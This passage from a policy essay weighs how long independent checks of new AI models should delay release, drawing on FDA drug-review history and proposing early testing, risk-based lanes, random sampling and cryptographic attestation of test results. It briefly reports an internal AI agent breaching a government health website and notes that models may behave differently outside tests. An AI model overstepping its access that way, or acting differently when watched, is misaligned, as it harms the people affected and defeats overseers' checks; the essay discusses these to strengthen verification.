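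If a competitor releases a similar model during the wait, customers lose less from the delay, but the delay also prevents less harm. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by about four months on its general capability index since January 2026. A verifier that blocks a dangerous closed model may therefore postpone the danger by only a few months, though defenders could use that time.

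Some models also prevent harm. A model good at hacking can find flaws for defenders to fix, so delaying its release leaves those flaws open for longer. This is OpenAI's objection to the Massachusetts reviews, and it means a larger *B* in the formula. A company could avoid much of this harm by giving selected defenders the model during the check, much as Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners.

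The calculation also assumes that the danger starts at release. The OpenAI agent that breached the Australian Medicare website was internal, so delaying a public launch would not have stopped it. A long wait could even increase the danger if the company spent the extra weeks using the model on its own work.

### What drug reviews have cost and saved

Drug regulation is the best-studied case of making a product wait for an official check. The FDA's median review took 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. After a further law in 2012, the median was 9.9 months, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024), which used data from 1,355 approvals.

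More money for reviewers probably explains much of that fall, but not all of it. The share of new drugs with a special designation or faster route rose from 49% to 74% between the first period and the last.

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* estimates the median time to approval in the 2025 fiscal year at eight months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones. These times are at least predictable. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the agency met its target date for 44 of the 46 new drugs it approved in 2025. A company can plan a launch much more easily around a fixed date than around a check of unknown length.

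With the invented numbers from above, checks as long as these would rarely be worth waiting for in AI:

| Length of the check | Irreversible harm needed to justify waiting, in weeks of benefit |
|---|---|
| One week | 24 |
| Two weeks, about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
| Six weeks | 143 |
| Eight months, the FDA's median for priority drugs | About 830 |
| 12 months, its median for standard drugs | About 1,240 |

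But the FDA also finds problems more often than the 5% assumed here. In 2025, it sent rejection letters for 18 novel drugs and approved 46, although a rejection may only mean the company has to send more information. If 20% of reports were wrong instead of 5%, the bar for an eight-month check would fall from about 830 to about 174. So estimating how often developers' reassuring reports are wrong is at least as important as shortening the check, and nobody has a good estimate.

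Economists disagree about whether faster drug reviews did more good than harm. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the speedup produced a net gain of $14 billion to $31 billion for patients and companies. To count the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, they used a database of problems that patients, doctors and manufacturers choose to report. By that count, Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart disease, had killed 1,349 people.

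Most such problems go unreported. Graham and colleagues compared Californian patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers, and their results imply roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths across the United States. Using those figures turns the gain into a loss of $1 billion to $201 billion. An FDA official dismissed the higher death toll because it came from a model full of assumptions. It's also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, so it may be unfair to blame all those deaths on the speed of the review.

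Even so, one mistake about a very widely used product can cancel the benefits of many good quick decisions. The case also shows that releasing first relies on somebody noticing the harm. Heart attacks are common among older people, so doctors had little reason to connect any particular one with a painkiller. It could be just as hard to trace harm to a model that made thousands of frauds slightly more convincing.

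Waiting can also mean losing very large benefits. The quick approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 improved public health and changed the course of the whole economy, so their *B* was enormous.

### Accelerated approval and late trials

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval program has also let drugs for serious conditions go on sale based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial doesn't show the benefit. The FDA reviews the early evidence before approving the drug, so this is stricter than counting an AI developer's own test results before an independent body has verified them.

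The time saved can be large. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* found that drugs with accelerated approval spent a median of 4.9 years in clinical development, compared with 7.2 years for drugs that used no expedited program. The two groups differ in other ways, so accelerated approval may not explain the whole gap.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It estimated that the roughly 179,000 people on Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, who got the drugs early gained about 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals, for one use each of nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pemetrexed, accounted for 68% of the gain.

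Most patients gained much less. Only 45% received a drug for a use that turned out to extend life, and 17%, or about 30,000 people, received one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer, so value for money depended heavily on the disease. The main measures were survival and spending, so a drug that relieved pain without extending life would appear to add cost without benefit.

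Trials meant to confirm a drug's benefit after approval have often been late. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had missed the deadline for their trials. The paper also examined 23 approvals that were based on trials without a comparison group and were later withdrawn, which took five years on average and more than ten in the slowest case.

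This undermines the earlier result that *h* must exceed 19, which assumed that a check takes as long after release as before it. Let *W* be the number of weeks a dangerous model stays in use if the company releases it now and the verifier later catches the problem. Waiting is then better when

*p* × *h* × (*s* × *W* + (1 − *s*) × *D*) > (1 − *p*) × *D* × *B*.

If the check would take six weeks before release, the bar falls quickly as the later withdrawal slips:

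| Time in use before withdrawal | Weekly harm needed to justify waiting, as a multiple of weekly benefit |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | 19 |
| Six months | 5.2 |
| One year | 2.7 |
| Two years, with no withdrawal because the weights are public | 1.4 |

The last row assumes that people use the model for two years. For a model with published weights, even gradual harm is therefore a strong reason to wait.

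For other models, a government could keep the later check on time by having it start earlier. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished sooner when companies had begun them before accelerated approval. An AI law could copy this by letting a result count provisionally only once a verifier has signed a contract, received access to the model and started work. It could also make the provisional status expire on a fixed date, so that the developer would lose it if the check ran late.

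### How quickly new models replace old ones

A check also has to fit between releases. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases shrank every year:

| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
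| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

This is one writer's count, and another person might define "flagship" differently. The figures for single companies are more useful here, since part of the industry-wide fall came from new developers joining in. Google's gap widened in 2026.

Anthropic releases models so often that it would have another ready before a six-week check of the last one ended. At that pace, it would release about eight models during an eight-month review like the FDA's.

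If different teams checked different models at the same time, each model would arrive six weeks late, but customers would get new ones as often as before. By Segreto's count, the seven developers released 23 models in the first half of 2026, so keeping up would take about five teams working without a break. With only one team, the queue would grow all year and the six-week delay would soon become months.

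Frequent releases also reduce the loss from each wait. Customers waiting for a new model still have the old one, so *B* is only the new model's improvement over it. That improvement may be small, because part of the recent speedup came from developers releasing minor updates instead of saving everything for a yearly launch. A patient with an untreatable cancer has no existing treatment to use in the meantime, which is one reason the harm from delaying drugs is a poor guide to the harm from delaying a chatbot.

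However, the harm also has to be measured as an increase. If an update adds almost no dangerous ability, holding it back prevents almost no harm. The hard cases are models that improve suddenly, because the benefit and the danger may both be large. Claude Mythos Preview was probably one of these, at least in its ability to exploit software flaws.

### Ways to shorten the wait

#### Testing during development

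A verifier can start while the model is still training, by studying the test methods, building its own tests and trying them on early snapshots. It then needs only to repeat the most important tests on the final version. If this left one week of work at the end instead of six, the bar for irreversible harm would fall from 142.5 to about 24. Even if the hurried final check caught only half of the wrong reports, the bar would be 38.

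The FDA recently tried something similar with its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which began in 2025 and aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Companies could submit an application in parts and had more contact with reviewers before and during review. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual.

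The program is also a warning. Critics suspected it favored companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as those on prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, though the health department says the program continues. It is too early to know whether the fast reviews missed anything, since some of the problems with Vioxx took years to emerge.

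One risk of testing an AI model early is that the final snapshot may be more capable than the ones the verifier studied, so the model still has to be tested properly in the last week. The UK's AI Security Institute had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, but that was enough to produce a clear result because it had already built the hacking range.

#### Checks scaled to risk

The calculation supports a long wait for only a few kinds of release, mainly models whose weights the developer will publish and models that might help someone cause an irreversible disaster. A regulator could allow all other releases immediately and check them later. The FDA mostly grants its faster priority review to drugs expected to bring a larger benefit, but for AI the likely danger matters at least as much.

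Someone has to assign a model to a lane before the check takes place. If the assignment depends on the developer's own tests, a company could avoid the slow lane with the kind of flawed result that the check is supposed to catch. A regulator would do better to use facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether the weights will be public, how much computing power went into training, and whether the previous model was already close to a danger threshold.

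Fast-tracked models could still get a brief check. Filipinos who can't wait for a national birth certificate can ask to have their local one authenticated. AI customers could similarly get quick confirmation of where a test result came from and which model produced it.

#### Random sampling

A regulator could also hold only one in five releases, chosen at random, for a full check. This would cut the average wait from six weeks to just over one. But *H* would still have to exceed 142.5 for waiting to be worthwhile, because sampling divides both the harm prevented and the benefits lost by five. Leaving four in five releases unchecked is also hard to defend where a single bad one could cause a catastrophe.

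Sampling helps mainly by deterring developers, who can't know which releases the verifier will choose. If the verifier chose one in five releases at random, a company with eight releases a year would have an 83% chance of facing at least one full check.

Random checking works better within a single report. Suppose a system card contains 200 results, ten of them wrong, and a verifier re-runs 20 chosen at random. If a re-run always exposes a wrong result, the verifier has a 66% chance of finding at least one. Re-running 20 results could take days instead of weeks, and finding one error would justify checking the rest. The verifier should still check the results closest to a danger threshold every time.

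### Proof that a stated test ran on a stated model

Computers could do part of the check at the moment of the test. *Attestable Audits*, published in 2025, proposes running safety benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's hardware that isolates a program and encrypts its memory. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the process has three steps:

1. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test questions and the scoring code into the protected environment.
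2. The environment runs the benchmark without revealing the model to the auditor or the questions to the developer.
3. The hardware produces a cryptographic signature that ties the score to those files, and the result goes into a public registry.

Anyone can then check the signature without repeating the test. The paper's working prototype ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Anthropic's own card doesn't make clear which snapshot produced the 0.58 virology score, and such a signature would have shown which one it was.

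The other approach is mathematical and needs no special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used a compact form of these proofs to show that a model with fixed, secret weights had reached a stated score on public questions. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls this "verifiable testing" and distinguishes it from proving how a developer trained a model or that the model gave a particular answer.

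These proofs take far more computing than the test itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes using protected hardware when AI helps assess grant applications, describes them as still "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Protected hardware is therefore more realistic for the largest models for now, but people must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protections.

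Both methods prove something quite narrow:

| Claim | Does the proof settle it? |
|---|---|
| This score came from this model, these questions and these settings | Yes |
| Nobody changed the score afterwards | Yes |
| The company released the same model | Only if somebody also compares the released version, including its safeguards |
| The company didn't run the test ten times and publish the best result | Only if the registry records every run |
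| The model hadn't trained on the questions | No |
| The model would behave the same way outside a test | No |
| The testers tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities | No |
| The test is a good measure of the danger | No |

A public registry of test plans, like the ones for drug trials, would help with the fourth claim without adding any delay. Checking the last four claims still takes people with time and expertise. For example, a signature would not have exposed the UK institute's setup error on its hacking range, because the computers ran exactly the files the testers had given them.

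The proofs also work much better for some tests than for others. A multiple-choice quiz is a fixed set of files, but an agent that spends 15 hours attacking a simulated network uses many machines and tools, all of which would have to be inside the protected environment. A chip also can't certify a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", because that claim rests on judgment as well as scores.

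For fixed tests, though, skipping the re-run could save verifiers time. A verifier that didn't have to re-run Anthropic's virology test could spend its six weeks building a harder one.
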